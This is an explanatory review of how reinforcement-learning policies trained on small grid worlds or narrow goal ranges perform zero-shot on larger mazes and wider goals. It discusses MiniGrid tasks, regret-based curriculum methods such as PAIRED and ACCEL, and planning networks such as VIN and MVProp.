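# Zero-shot generalisation of reinforcement-learning policies to larger environments and wider goal ranges

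## What does it mean to test a policy on a larger grid or a wider goal range?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, occasionally receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Training produces a policy, which is a rule that maps what the agent observes to its next action. In current work the policy is nearly always a neural network, and training changes the network's weights.

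For much of the field's history, researchers tested a policy in the same environment they had trained it in. Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with supervised learning, where training and test data are routinely separate. They note that policies developed this way do badly on even slightly altered levels and often fail when only the random seed for the starting position changes.

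Testing a policy on a different size or goal range is a stricter check. For example, a researcher might train a policy on 8×8 mazes, freeze its weights, and run it on 16×16 mazes. Or she might train a robot arm to reach points within 15 centimetres of its starting position, then set targets 30 centimetres away. The change can also go from large to small or from far to near. These tests are zero-shot because the policy does no further learning in the new variant. What they measure depends on which quantity changed, and people use "size" for several quantities.

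### The parts of a task

One example is DoorKey, a task in MiniGrid, which is a widely used library of two-dimensional grid worlds. *Minigrid & Miniworld* (Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues, 2023) describes these worlds as n×m tiles, each either empty or holding an object such as a wall, a key or a goal. In this task the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a green square.

The state is the complete description of this world at one moment, including where everything stands, which way the agent faces, and whether the door is locked. The observation is the part the agent receives. According to the *Door Key* page of the Farama Foundation, which maintains the library, the observation consists of a 7×7 patch of tiles with three numbers per tile, the agent's direction, and a text statement of the mission. There are seven actions, two of which have no use in this task. An episode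 is one attempt, and it ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of steps. Success at step t gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 × t/t_max, where t_max is the step limit, and failure gives 0. An agent that reaches the goal at half the limit receives 0.55.

In standard notation a task is a Markov decision process, a tuple (S, A, R, T, p). S is the set of states and A the set of actions. R is the reward function. T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of landing in state s′ after action a in state s, and p is the distribution of starting states. If the agent sees less than the full state, as in DoorKey, the tuple also needs a set of observations O and a function φ that turns states into observations. The policy π(a | s) gives a probability for each action, and it may take the history of the episode as input as well as the latest observation. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected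 return:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward 13 steps away keeps 88 per cent of its value and one 100 steps away keeps 37 per cent.

### Families of tasks and the zero-shot test

A Markov decision process describes a single task. Comparing grid sizes requires describing many related tasks together, and Kirk and colleagues use the contextual Markov decision process for this. It adds a set of contexts C and a probability distribution over them. A context c identifies one level and can be a random seed, a grid width, the coordinates of a goal, or a list of several such values. It may influence the starting states, transitions, reward and observations. The set of actions is the same for every context, and the context stays fixed during an episode.

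A zero-shot test then needs two subsets of C, one for training and one for testing. The agent may practise on levels from C_train, up to some agreed number of steps. Its score is

J(π) = the expected return of π over contexts drawn from C_test,

and neither training in the test levels nor data from them is allowed. In a goal-range test the context sets the reward, since reward depends on reaching the goal. The policy then usually needs to be told the goal, or no single policy could do well across the family. A policy that receives the goal as part of its input is a goal-conditioned policy.

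This definition also covers tests that have nothing to do with scale. The standard protocol for Procgen, a suite of procedurally generated video games, is to train on 200 levels and test on the full distribution they came from, so the test levels are new but in-distribution. *Contextual Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Reef Monitoring* (2026) instead tests on held-out colours. In its MiniGrid experiments, where the context is the target's colour, the agent trains on red, green, yellow and grey targets and is tested on blue and purple ones. The paper compares two policy architectures, and the one that did better on the training colours did much worse on the unseen ones.

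Grid widths and goal distances have an order, so a test can interpolate between training values or extrapolate beyond them. This distinction doesn't apply to unordered features such as colour. If a policy trains on grids of width 6, 8 and 12, a test at width 10 is interpolation, while a test at width 5 or 16 is extrapolation because both widths lie outside the training range.

With two ordered factors there is an intermediate case, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. Suppose training covers grids of every width from 6 to 16 with at most five inner walls, and also 8×8 grids with up to twenty. A 10×10 grid with twelve walls then combines a width and a wall count that the policy has seen separately but never together. Researchers cannot test any of this if they can control only the random seed, which is Kirk and colleagues' main complaint about benchmarks that rely purely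 on procedural generation.

### Five quantities that go by the name of size

The example is a 5×5 maze in which S marks the start, G the goal and # a wall. The agent moves between squares that share an edge.

```
S . # . .
. . # . G
. . # . .
. . # . .
. . . . .
```

The only way past the wall is along the bottom row, so the shortest path goes down the left edge, across the bottom and up the right edge, taking 11 moves. At least five quantities describe the size of this task, and each can change while the other four stay the same: the dimensions of the grid, the number of obstacles, the number of objects (things the agent can handle, such as keys, balls and boxes), the length of the shortest path, and the goal region (the squares where the goal may appear).

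| Change to the maze | Grid | Walls | Objects | Shortest path | Goal squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5×5 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Add three empty rows below and three empty columns on the right | 8×8 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Put two more walls on squares off the route | 5×5 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Put two balls on squares off the route | 5×5 | 4 | 2 | 11 | 1 |
| Move the top wall tile to the bottom of its column | 5×5 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
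| Let the goal also appear in the top row, just right of the wall | 5×5 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 2 |

In the second row of the table, the floor area more than doubles, but an agent that knows the route needs as many moves as before. Moving one wall tile, by contrast, cuts the path by more than half without changing the grid's dimensions. Path length is close to the horizon, the number of steps a competent policy needs, but not identical to it. A MiniGrid agent uses an action for every turn, so if it starts facing down, the 11-move route takes 13 steps.

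Existing benchmarks separate these quantities to different degrees. MiniGrid's Crossing tasks, in which the agent finds its way through gaps in walls or rivers of lava, have two numbers in their names. The Farama Foundation defines S as the side of the map and N as the number of crossings, so S9N2 and S9N3 differ only in crossings, while S9N3 and S11N5 differ in both. The mazes in *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) are always 15×15 and contain 0 to 60 blocks, so only the obstacles are varied directly, although path length will tend to rise with them. The largest DoorKey task has one key and one door, like the smallest, but its grid is larger and the walk is longer.

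Some tests change several things at once. *COvolve* (2026), a system in which language models write both the policies and the training levels, includes a test on the 16×16 DoorKey. It describes that level as different from the training levels in structure, in scale (grid size and path length together) and in the order in which things have to happen, so a failure there would be hard to attribute to size.

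Grid dimensions are not always comparable between libraries. MiniGrid counts the outer wall as part of the grid, so a 5×5 level has only nine interior tiles and a 16×16 level has 196. Some later maze libraries leave the wall out, so a maze they list as 13×13 would be 15×15 in MiniGrid.

### What the network can take in

A policy can be tested on a larger level only if its network can process the larger input. Some networks receive the whole map as one long list of numbers, and their first layer has a set of weights for each number. With three numbers per tile, a 10×10 map gives 300 inputs and a 16×16 map gives 768. A network built for the smaller map has no weights for the other 468 inputs, so it cannot run on the larger map, regardless of what the policy learned.

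One way round this is to pad every small map with blank tiles up to the largest size in the planned test. The shapes then match, but the weights for the outer tiles have received only blanks during training. A convolutional network, which applies the same small filter at every position, can process a map of any size as long as no later layer flattens the result into a list of fixed length. Relational policies and networks with built-in planning, covered in later sections, avoid a fixed input in other ways.

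The most common solution in grid worlds is an egocentric view, a window of fixed size that moves with the agent. MiniGrid's 7×7 patch, which extends in front of the agent, yields 147 numbers whatever the size of the level. However, the agent sees a smaller share of a larger level. The patch has 49 tiles, which is more than a 5×5 level contains, but at most about half of a 10×10 level and 19 per cent of a 16×16 level. In a larger level, the agent therefore also has to search for things that it could see at once in a smaller one, and it may have to remember where they were.

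The input stays the same size on a larger grid if the view is cropped to a fixed window, but not if the full map is only centred on the agent. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) offers both kinds of input for the same three mazes. Its first-person view covers 2×3 cells in every maze. Its full view keeps the agent in the middle and shifts the map around it. Because the agent might be in any corner, the full view of a maze of height h and width w must cover (2h−1)×(2w−1) cells, which is 19×19 for a 10×10 maze and 31×31 for a 16×16 one.

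Goal-conditioned robot policies do not have this problem. A target position is three coordinates however far away it is, so the network can always process it. The coordinates may be larger than any the network received in training, and the software will not flag this.

### The test beds

Most of the environments that come in several sizes in this literature are from MiniGrid. Its DoorKey environment has 5×5, 6×6, 8×8 and 16×16 versions. EnvPool, a library that runs many environments in parallel, lists the same four sizes for Empty, a bare room with a goal.

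Procedurally generated mazes are the other common environment. *TRACED* (2025) uses a typical set-up, in which a generator supplies new 15×15 MiniGrid mazes throughout training. Each maze has up to 60 walls and random positions for the agent and goal, and the agent has a 5×5 view. The zero-shot test uses hand-designed layouts, such as long corridors and four connected rooms, as well as mazes from other generators.

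Sokoban is a puzzle in which the agent pushes boxes onto marked squares. It cannot pull them, so a single push into a corner may leave the level unsolvable. Kirk and colleagues group Sokoban with the procedurally generated grids. It is useful for testing scale because both the grid and the number of boxes can grow.

The Fetch tasks use a simulated robot arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. Depending on the task, the arm has to move its gripper to a target, push a box or slide a puck to one, or pick up a box and carry it there, according to the Farama Foundation's *Fetch* page. The tasks have explicit goal ranges. In the reaching task, according to the Farama Foundation's *Reach* page, the simulator draws the target within 0.15 metres of the gripper's starting position along each axis, counts the attempt as a success when the gripper is less than 0.05 metres from the target, and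 stops after 50 steps. Because the range applies to each axis separately, a target in a corner of the cube is 0.26 metres from the starting position, so "goals within 0.15 metres" would misdescribe the training set.

In the pushing task, the simulator places the block and the target independently, each within 0.15 metres of the gripper along two axes, according to the Farama Foundation's *Push* page. The block may have to travel as much as 0.42 metres, or it may start within 0.05 metres of its target, in which case the task is complete before the arm moves. The same episodes can therefore rank quite differently depending on whether the goal range is defined by position or by distance to travel.

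LIBERO, from 2023, is a set of simulated table-top manipulation suites in which a robot arm receives camera images and a written instruction. Three of the suites each vary one thing: the arrangement of the objects, the objects themselves, or the goal. Another, usually called LIBERO-Long, has longer tasks that chain several steps. Researchers generally train LIBERO policies to imitate human demonstrations first, then apply reinforcement learning if they use it.

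### Zero-shot and few-shot tests

Under the definition from Kirk and colleagues, a zero-shot score is the return within a single episode. A policy may adapt during that episode, but if it carries information from one test episode into the next, the test is few-shot, even if its weights never change. This applies to policies that improve over repeated attempts at a new task by using a memory of earlier episodes, including their actions and the rewards that followed.

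*Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (Pappalardo, 2026) describes an experiment that a reader could easily mistake for a size test. The agent first trains on goals that it sets for itself in a benchmark called 4Rooms-Small, which uses a 13×13 grid. "Small" refers to the number of rules, at most two, that the agent has to trigger before the goal becomes achievable. Pappalardo then tests the policy in standard MiniGrid tasks of several sizes. The policy can run on any grid because it sees only a 5×5 patch. Each run has 30 consecutive episodes. The first 20 are for adaptation, and the score is the mean return over the last ten.

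On DoorKey, the policy's mean return was 0.27 at 5×5, 0.24 at 8×8 and 0.11 at 16×16, compared with 0.05, 0.01 and 0.00 for random actions. These results are weak evidence about the effect of grid size, although the decline is in the expected direction. The standard deviations over four training runs (0.35, 0.24 and 0.12) are at least as large as the means. DoorKey was also a new task for this policy at every size, and two of the three grids are smaller than the training grid. In addition, MiniGrid's formula gives a lower return for slow success as well as for failure.

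A few-shot score can be far from a zero-shot one when a policy keeps its history across episodes. *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests such policies and reports both the average return over all test episodes and the return in the last one. For one baseline, on unseen levels of a MiniGrid task in which the agent has to open a door, the average was 0.04 and the return in the last episode was 0.55. Neither figure is a zero-shot score, which would have to come from the first episode alone.

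## How far do agents trained on small grids get in larger ones?

*Teaching a Machine to Read Maps with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Brunner, Richter and colleagues, 2017) reports one of the oldest and best results in mazes larger than the training ones. The agent was trained in mazes of 5×5 to 13×13 cells and then tested in mazes of up to 21×21. It sees a three-dimensional maze in first person and receives a rough compass reading and a map with the target marked by an X. The map does not show the agent's own position, so the agent has to work out where it is by matching what it sees against the map, and then walk to the target.

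The training set had 100 mazes, 20 of each size. The test set had 900 other mazes, 100 of each size. An attempt failed if the agent had not found the target within 4,500 steps.

| Maze size | 5×5 | 7×7 | 9×9 | 11×11 | 13×13 | 15×15 | 17×17 | 19×19 | 21×21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets found | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 98% | 93% | 93% | 91% |

Every test maze was new, so the scores up to 13×13 show that an unfamiliar layout alone lowered performance by almost nothing. Scores fell another 8 percentage points from 13×13 to 21×21. The outermost cells are always wall, so the space inside grew about threefold, from 121 to 361 cells.

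However, this agent differs from an ordinary neural policy because one of its four modules contains a shortest-path algorithm that Brunner and colleagues wrote by hand. The first module turns the camera image into a small map of the visible surroundings. The second slides that map across the full one to estimate how likely the agent is to be at each location. The third learns which parts of the map are wall, floor and target, and passes the result to the path algorithm, which computes the best next direction from every location. The fourth is a small network that chooses actions based on the recommended direction, the distance to the target, a measure of uncertainty in the position estimate, the compass reading and the last reward.

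The fourth module receives the same instruction to go north in a 5×5 maze as in a 21×21 one. The hand-written algorithm finds the longer route, and because the agent has a map, it doesn't have to search for the target. The 91 per cent is therefore good evidence that learned localisation still works in three times the area, but little evidence about whether reinforcement learning produces route-finding that scales. (The next section covers networks that learn to plan internally.) Brunner and colleagues also trained the fourth module alone, with perfect information about position and direction. The full agent needed many more steps than this one, mostly because it kept turning to check where it was.

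### How unsupervised environment design works

For policies with no planner and no map, much of the evidence comes from work on how to choose training levels. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, gave this problem its name. In unsupervised environment design, the researcher specifies only what may vary, such as the positions of the walls, the goal and the agent. A program then picks the actual levels during training, in a repeating loop:

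1. A generator proposes a level.
2. The program estimates how much better the agent could do there.
3. The agent trains on levels where that estimate is high, and the loop starts again with the improved agent.

The quantity in step 2 is the regret. For a policy π on a level θ,

Regret(π, θ) = V(π*, θ) − V(π, θ),

where V is the expected return and π* is the best possible policy for that level. MiniGrid's reward formula with a limit of 250 steps gives some idea of how regret ranks levels. The levels below are invented, and the figures ignore discounting.

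| Level | Best return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room, goal 10 steps away, agent takes 12 | 0.964 | 0.957 | 0.007 |
| Maze with a 50-step solution that the agent never finds | 0.82 | 0 | 0.82 |
| Maze with a 150-step solution that the agent never finds | 0.46 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Goal walled in on all sides | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Regret is almost zero in the open room, which the agent has nearly mastered, and zero in the maze with the walled-in goal, which no agent could reach. Of the two mazes that the agent fails, the one with the shorter solution has the higher regret, so training moves on to long routes only after the agent can manage shorter ones.

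Two simpler ways of choosing levels ignore regret. Domain randomisation places everything at random, whatever the agent can already do. It rarely produces anything like a maze, since scattered blocks seldom line up into corridors. Minimax training uses an adversary to look for the levels where the agent's return is lowest. By that measure, the walled-in goal in the table above is as good a choice as either maze, even though the agent can learn nothing from it.

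Calculating regret requires the best possible return, which is unknown for a newly generated maze. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. An adversary network builds a maze by placing the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 blocks. The antagonist and the main agent, the protagonist, each attempt the maze several times. PAIRED estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. The adversary's reward is this difference, so it gets no reward for an impossible maze, where neither agent can reach the goal.

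Dennis and colleagues prove that if this three-way game reaches an equilibrium in which the adversary and the antagonist jointly play their best response, the protagonist's policy minimises its worst-case regret. They also prove that minimising worst-case regret yields a policy that succeeds on every solvable level, provided that such a policy exists and that the gap between the worst success and the best failure exceeds the spread of rewards within each group. MiniGrid's reward does not meet this second condition, since successes earn anything from 0.1 to nearly 1 and failures earn 0. A more basic limit for a size test is that both results cover only the levels the generator can build, so with a generator of 15×15 mazes they guarantee nothing about 51×51 ones.

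### Were PAIRED's test mazes larger?

Dennis and colleagues tested their agents on hand-designed levels, with ten attempts for each of five training runs. On a level called Labyrinth, PAIRED agents succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, minimax agents in 10 per cent and domain-randomisation agents in none. On another level, called Maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 per cent of attempts and the other two groups in none.

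These results apparently test agents on longer horizons and different wall arrangements, but on grids of the same size. Dennis and colleagues state that the environments in the paper are 15×15 tiles with a border of walls, and they give no separate size for the test levels. They say Labyrinth and Maze differ from the other levels in having a much longer and more difficult path to the goal.

The comparison with domain randomisation has also not held up. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) reports results on levels with the same names. Agents trained with domain randomisation solved Labyrinth in 45 per cent of attempts and Maze in 43 per cent, each with a standard error of 23 points. The PAIRED results, from a later set of runs, were 45 and 2 per cent. The domain-randomisation baseline sampled between 0 and 60 blocks per maze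 and trained for about 350 million steps, but Parker-Holder and colleagues did not investigate why it did so much better than the earlier one. The original 0 per cent therefore seems to reflect the earlier baseline more than a limit of training on random levels.

### From 15×15 to 51×51 and 101×101

Training PAIRED's adversary is difficult, because it has to place dozens of objects before it learns whether the maze was any good. Prioritised level replay (PLR) does without it. A random generator supplies levels, and the program stores those with the highest estimated regret in a buffer. In the version that Parker-Holder and colleagues used, the agent trains only on levels from the buffer. There is no second agent either, so the regret estimate comes from the agent's own predictions:

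score = (1/T) Σₜ max( Σₖ₌ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ δₖ , 0 ), with δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ).

Here V is the agent's estimate of future return, T is the length of the episode and λ is a smoothing constant between 0 and 1. Each δ measures how much better or worse a step turned out than the agent had predicted, and the score averages the positive surprises. The score tends to be high on levels that the agent solves only some of the time. A solvable maze that the agent has never solved has high true regret, but it may score low because the agent gets no unexpected reward there.

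Random generation also becomes less likely to produce a useful level as the agent improves. Parker-Holder and colleagues' method, ACCEL, therefore edits levels that have already proved useful, starting from empty rooms. After the agent has trained on a level from the buffer, ACCEL makes a few changes to it, such as adding or removing blocks or moving the goal. It then runs the agent on the edited level without training and keeps the level if the score is high. This relies on the assumption that small edits change the regret only slightly. In the experiments, ACCEL's levels soon had more blocks and longer solutions than those of the other methods.

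All the agents trained on 15×15 grids, with a limit of 250 steps per episode. Parker-Holder and colleagues first tested them on twelve held-out maze environments, where ACCEL's agents had an average success rate of 90 per cent, compared with 71 per cent for PLR and 62 per cent for domain randomisation. They then ran the same trained networks in 51×51 mazes from the PerfectMaze generator, with a limit of more than 5,000 steps. Five networks per method made 100 attempts each. ACCEL's agents succeeded in 53 per cent of attempts and PLR's in 25 per cent, while the other methods failed.

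A 51×51 maze has 2,401 tiles inside its border, about fourteen times the 169 in a 15×15 maze. These agents faced a much larger increase than the threefold one in the map-reading experiment, and they had neither a map nor a path algorithm, so 53 per cent is a strong result.

The test mazes were denser as well as larger than the training levels for domain randomisation and PLR. A perfect maze has no loops, so exactly one route connects any two points. Building one inside a 15×15 border, with corridors and walls one tile wide, takes 72 blocks, but the random generator for those two methods placed at most 60. The twelve held-out environments included a smaller version of PerfectMaze, and ACCEL's agents solved 93 per cent of those mazes. For ACCEL, most of the fall to 53 per cent therefore came with the larger grid and longer routes. PLR scored 62 per cent on the smaller version and domain randomisation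 45 per cent, so both already had some trouble with this kind of maze.

This performance almost disappeared at 101×101, which has 58 times the interior of the training mazes. ACCEL's agents succeeded in 8 per cent of attempts, or 7 per cent in a variant that started from random levels instead of empty rooms. PLR and domain randomisation both reached 4 per cent. The section on reporting covers whether a gap between 4 and 8 per cent is meaningful. Domain randomisation had already failed at 51×51, so its 4 per cent probably doesn't reflect skill at navigating large mazes. A few mazes in which the goal happened to be near the start would be enough to produce it.

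### What the largest mazes demand

The agents observe 147 numbers, which matches MiniGrid's 7×7 view. That view covers 22 per cent of a 15×15 level, 1.9 per cent of a 51×51 level and 0.5 per cent of a 101×101 level, so in the large mazes the agent almost always sees only nearby corridor. Parker-Holder and colleagues remark that the 101×101 maze would be hard even for people, because they would have to keep track of their position the whole time to explore all of it.

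The policy does have a memory, because it uses an LSTM, a type of network that carries an internal state from one step to the next. But training episodes lasted at most 250 steps, so the network never had to keep information for longer than that. An attempt on a 51×51 grid can last twenty times as long.

Parker-Holder and colleagues observed that the agents that succeeded roughly followed the left-hand rule, which means keeping the wall on one's left and following it. In a maze without loops, this eventually leads through every corridor. The rule needs almost no memory, since the next move depends only on the nearby walls and the direction of travel. It also works the same way in a maze of any size, which may be why it transferred.

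Following the left wall is slow, but the step limit was high enough for it to work. A 51×51 perfect maze with one-tile corridors has 625 cells joined by 624 passages. Following the wall all the way round covers each passage twice, which takes 2,496 moves. Turns take extra actions in MiniGrid, but even in the worst layout the whole tour takes under 4,200 actions. An agent that followed the rule without mistakes would therefore have found the goal every time. In the 47 per cent of attempts that failed, the agent must have departed from the rule, for example by turning back halfway along a corridor or getting stuck in a repeating pattern.

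At 101×101 the full tour is four times as long. If an agent has a 53 per cent chance of completing the shorter tour without a fatal mistake, and mistakes are equally likely at every step, its chance of completing the longer one is 0.53⁴, or 8 per cent. This matches ACCEL's score, but probably partly by luck. The same calculation for PLR gives 0.4 per cent, a tenth of what its agents achieved, and an average over several networks of different quality need not follow the formula. The calculation still illustrates that a policy could follow the same rule equally well in both mazes and score far lower in the larger one.

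PerfectMaze also favours wall-following because its mazes have no loops. In a maze with loops, an agent following the left-hand wall can circle a detached block of wall forever and never reach a goal on the other side of the corridor. To escape, it must recognise that it has been there before, which requires memory. A 53 per cent success rate in large loop-free mazes is therefore not evidence that the same agents could explore a large building with several routes between rooms.

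### More recent results

*TRACED* (2025) builds on ACCEL but ranks levels differently. It adds a second term to the regret estimate, the error of a learned model that predicts the agent's next observation. It also prioritises levels that seem to help the agent on other levels, measured by how far the estimated difficulty of the other replayed levels falls after practice. Its tests include PerfectMaze at 51×51 and 100×100.

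| Method | PerfectMaze, smaller version | 51×51 | 100×100 or 101×101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation (Parker-Holder and colleagues) | 45% | fails | 4% |
| PLR (Parker-Holder and colleagues) | 62% | 25% | 4% |
| ACCEL (Parker-Holder and colleagues) | 93% | 53% | 8% |
| ACCEL, as re-run for *TRACED* | – | 20% | 12% |
| *TRACED* | 66% | 27% | 10% |

The newer method scored higher than the re-run of ACCEL at 51×51 and about the same at 100×100, after 10,000 network updates against ACCEL's 20,000. These results don't establish progress on the 53 per cent that the original ACCEL scored in 2022, because the re-run scored only 20 per cent, and that difference is far larger than the one between the two methods. The re-run collected experience with 16 parallel workers instead of 32, which would halve the experience behind each update if nothing else changed. *TRACED* gives the number of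 workers as a reason why some baseline scores may differ from the original ones.

Success rates also vary widely between training runs. At 51×51 they are 27 ± 23 per cent for the newer method and 20 ± 25 for ACCEL, and at 100×100 they are 10 ± 14 and 12 ± 28. The 28 must be a standard deviation across the ten runs, because success rates that average 12 per cent cannot have a standard error that large. It is close to the largest standard deviation possible with that average, and could come from, for example, one network that solved nine mazes in ten and nine that solved hardly any. In that case, 12 per cent would not be typical of any agent, and training on small mazes would occasionally produce a policy that works at 100×100, but not reliably.

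Agents now score close to the maximum on grids of the size they trained on. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces PATH, which explicitly orders levels by difficulty. Each sequence begins with an empty room and adds one to five blocks at a time. The agent moves to the next level only when its average return passes a threshold, and PATH drops the sequence if the agent is stuck for too long. A second phase uses regret to decide where to train, but the maze experiments never reached it within 20,000 updates, so random sequences with a check for mastery were enough to produce the maze results.

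PATH's agents solved 99.4 per cent of 1,000 random 15×15 layouts, compared with 97.7 per cent for PLR, 97.6 for ACCEL and 95.0 for domain randomisation. The differences were much wider on ten hand-made mazes, where PATH averaged 98 per cent and ACCEL and PLR both averaged around 80.

Most random layouts are too easy to distinguish between the methods. They have at most 60 blocks on 169 tiles, which leaves nearly two thirds of the floor or more open, so an agent can often head almost straight for the goal. A policy can score well over 90 per cent without having learned to search long corridors systematically, which is most of what it must do in a 51×51 maze. PLR and ACCEL differ by a tenth of a percentage point on the random layouts, but in the 2022 experiments one solved twice as many 51×51 mazes as the other. The two comparisons come from separate training runs, so the contrast is not exact,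 but it is large enough that PATH's score at 51×51 cannot be predicted from its 99.4 per cent. Domain randomisation solved 95 per cent of the random layouts but was among the methods that failed in the larger mazes.

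## Can a network that plans internally handle larger maps than it trained on?

The map-reading agent in the previous section handled mazes with three times its training area because a hand-written shortest-path algorithm did the route-finding. Other designs build the route-finding into the neural network itself, where training can shape it. Such a network should transfer well to larger maps, because a shortest-path algorithm works the same way on a map of any size. One such network, the value propagation network, was trained by reinforcement learning and reached the goal on every 64×64 test map, though these maps had scattered obstacles rather than winding corridors. The networks that solve the longest mazes learned by imitating expert paths in mazes of the same size, so their results are not evidence of transfer.

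### Value iteration on a small grid

Most of these networks are based on value iteration, a standard planning algorithm. It gives each state a value, which is the highest expected return available from there, and finds the values by repeating one update:

Vₙ₊₁(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) Vₙ(s′) ]

Vₙ(s) is the estimated value of state s after n repetitions. The expression in square brackets is the reward for action a plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible outcomes. The new estimate is the highest value of this expression across all actions. With enough repetitions the estimates converge on the true values, and an agent that always takes the action with the highest value then behaves optimally.

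In a grid world, the update for a square uses only its neighbours, so information about the goal spreads by one square per repetition. The maze below is the 5×5 example from the first section, with the start in the top left corner. Suppose entering the goal earns 1, every other move earns 0, γ is 0.9 and every value estimate starts at 0. Each number is the repetition at which that square's estimate first rises above 0.

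```
11 10  #  2  1
10  9  #  1  G
 9  8  #  2  1
 8  7  #  3  2
 7  6  5  4  3
```

The squares next to the goal get a value of 1 in the first repetition, the squares beyond them get 0.9 in the second, and the start gets 0.35 in the eleventh. After ten repetitions, every action at the start still has an estimate of 0, so the agent could only guess. The number of repetitions needed depends on the length of the route, not the straight-line distance. Without the wall, the goal would be five moves away and five repetitions would be enough.

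### The value iteration network

In *Value Iteration Networks*, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016) showed that a convolutional network can carry out this update. At each square, a convolutional filter computes a weighted sum of the surrounding numbers. If the weights are discounted transition probabilities, this sum is the expression in square brackets. With one filter per action, each square gets a score for every action, and the highest score becomes the square's new value.

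The value iteration network, or VIN, has three stages:

1. A small convolutional network turns a picture of the map into a reward for each square.
2. The planning module applies the update K times, with the same filters each time.
3. The network looks up the action scores at the agent's own square, and a final layer turns them into action probabilities.

Training adjusts the rewards and the filters together, using feedback only on the actions. The network receives no wall labels and no description of how the agent moves.

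The network can process a map of any size. Its repetitions share their weights, so it can also run more of them on a larger map without further training. Sharing the weights also helps with learning. When Tamar and colleagues gave each repetition its own weights, success on 16×16 maps fell from 99.3 to 95.6 per cent with the full training data, and from 98.2 to 91.9 per cent with a fifth of it.

In the main experiments, the network learned by imitation to predict the next step along shortest paths. The training set had 5,000 maps with random obstacles and seven shortest paths per map. A smaller experiment used reinforcement learning, starting with goals one step away and moving them further off as the agent improved. The table compares the network's success rates on new maps with those of an ordinary convolutional network.

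| Map size | VIN, imitation | Ordinary network, imitation | VIN, reinforcement learning | Ordinary network, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 90.9% | 86.9% |
| 16×16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 82.5% | 33.1% |
| 28×28 | 97% | 74.2% | – | – |

The VIN's advantage grows with map size, but each row of the table comes from networks trained and tested at that size, so the table contains no zero-shot size test. K also rose with map size, from 10 for 8×8 maps to 20 for 16×16 and 36 for 28×28, which was enough for information about the goal to reach every part of maps with scattered obstacles.

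Accuracy on single steps is a poor guide to success over a whole route. On 28×28 maps, a comparison network whose first filter spanned the entire map predicted the expert's next step slightly better than the VIN did (a loss of 0.09 against 0.11), but it reached the goal in only 76.6 per cent of attempts. Tamar and colleagues conclude that the VIN's mistakes fall on less important parts of the route. A step that differs from the expert's can be equally good, whereas a single step into an obstacle ends the attempt.

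### How a network represents walls

A VIN can run on a larger map than it trained on, but the way it represents walls can make it fail there. Its filters are the same at every square, so the planning module calculates the effect of a move east in the same way whether the next square is floor or wall. In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) inspected a trained VIN and found that it made up for this by giving walls a large negative reward.

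Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues (2018) explain in *Value Propagation Networks* why this workaround can fail on larger maps. Suppose each step reduces the reward by 0.01 and the network has learned a penalty of 0.5 for passing through a wall. Ignoring discounting, a detour is better if it adds fewer than 50 steps. If no training map requires a longer detour, the penalty always works and training gives no reason to increase it. On a larger map, the only open route may be 80 steps longer than the route through the wall, and the agent will then walk into the wall.

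"Value Propagation Networks" proposes two networks to deal with this. The first, VProp, learns for each square a number p between 0 and 1 that controls how much value passes through it, so a wall can have a p of 0. VProp also learns a reward for entering each square and a penalty for leaving it, so a large penalty can represent a wall too.

The second network, MVProp, has no negative rewards, so blocking the flow of value is the only way for it to represent a wall. Each square has a reward r(s) and a propagation value p(s), and the estimates start at v₀(s) = r(s). The update is

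vₖ(s) = max( vₖ₋₁(s), maxₛ′ [ r(s) + p(s)(vₖ₋₁(s′) − r(s)) ] ),

where s′ ranges over the neighbouring squares. If p(s) is 0, the square keeps its own reward whatever its neighbours are worth. If p(s) is 0.95 on open floor, where the reward is 0, and the goal has a reward of 1, then a square d steps from the goal gets a value of 0.95ᵈ. The agent moves to the neighbour with the highest value, which takes it along a shortest route on a map of any size, provided there are enough repetitions.

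The repeated part of MVProp has no weights of its own, so the network only has to learn r and p for each kind of square. A small map can contain every kind.

### Training small and testing large

Nardelli and colleagues trained all their networks by reinforcement learning, without expert paths. In the first set of experiments, randomly placed blocks covered 30 per cent of each map, the agent could move in eight directions, and an attempt ended if the agent hit a wall. The training maps were apparently 32×32. The table gives average success rates over five training runs, with 90 per cent confidence intervals. The 16×16 maps come from the original VIN experiments.

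| Test maps | VIN | VProp | MVProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16×16 | 63.6 ± 13.2% | 94.4 ± 5.6% | 100% |
| 32×32 | 15.6 ± 5.3% | 68.8 ± 27.2% | 100% |
| 64×64 | 4.0 ± 4.1% | 53.2 ± 31.8% | 100% |

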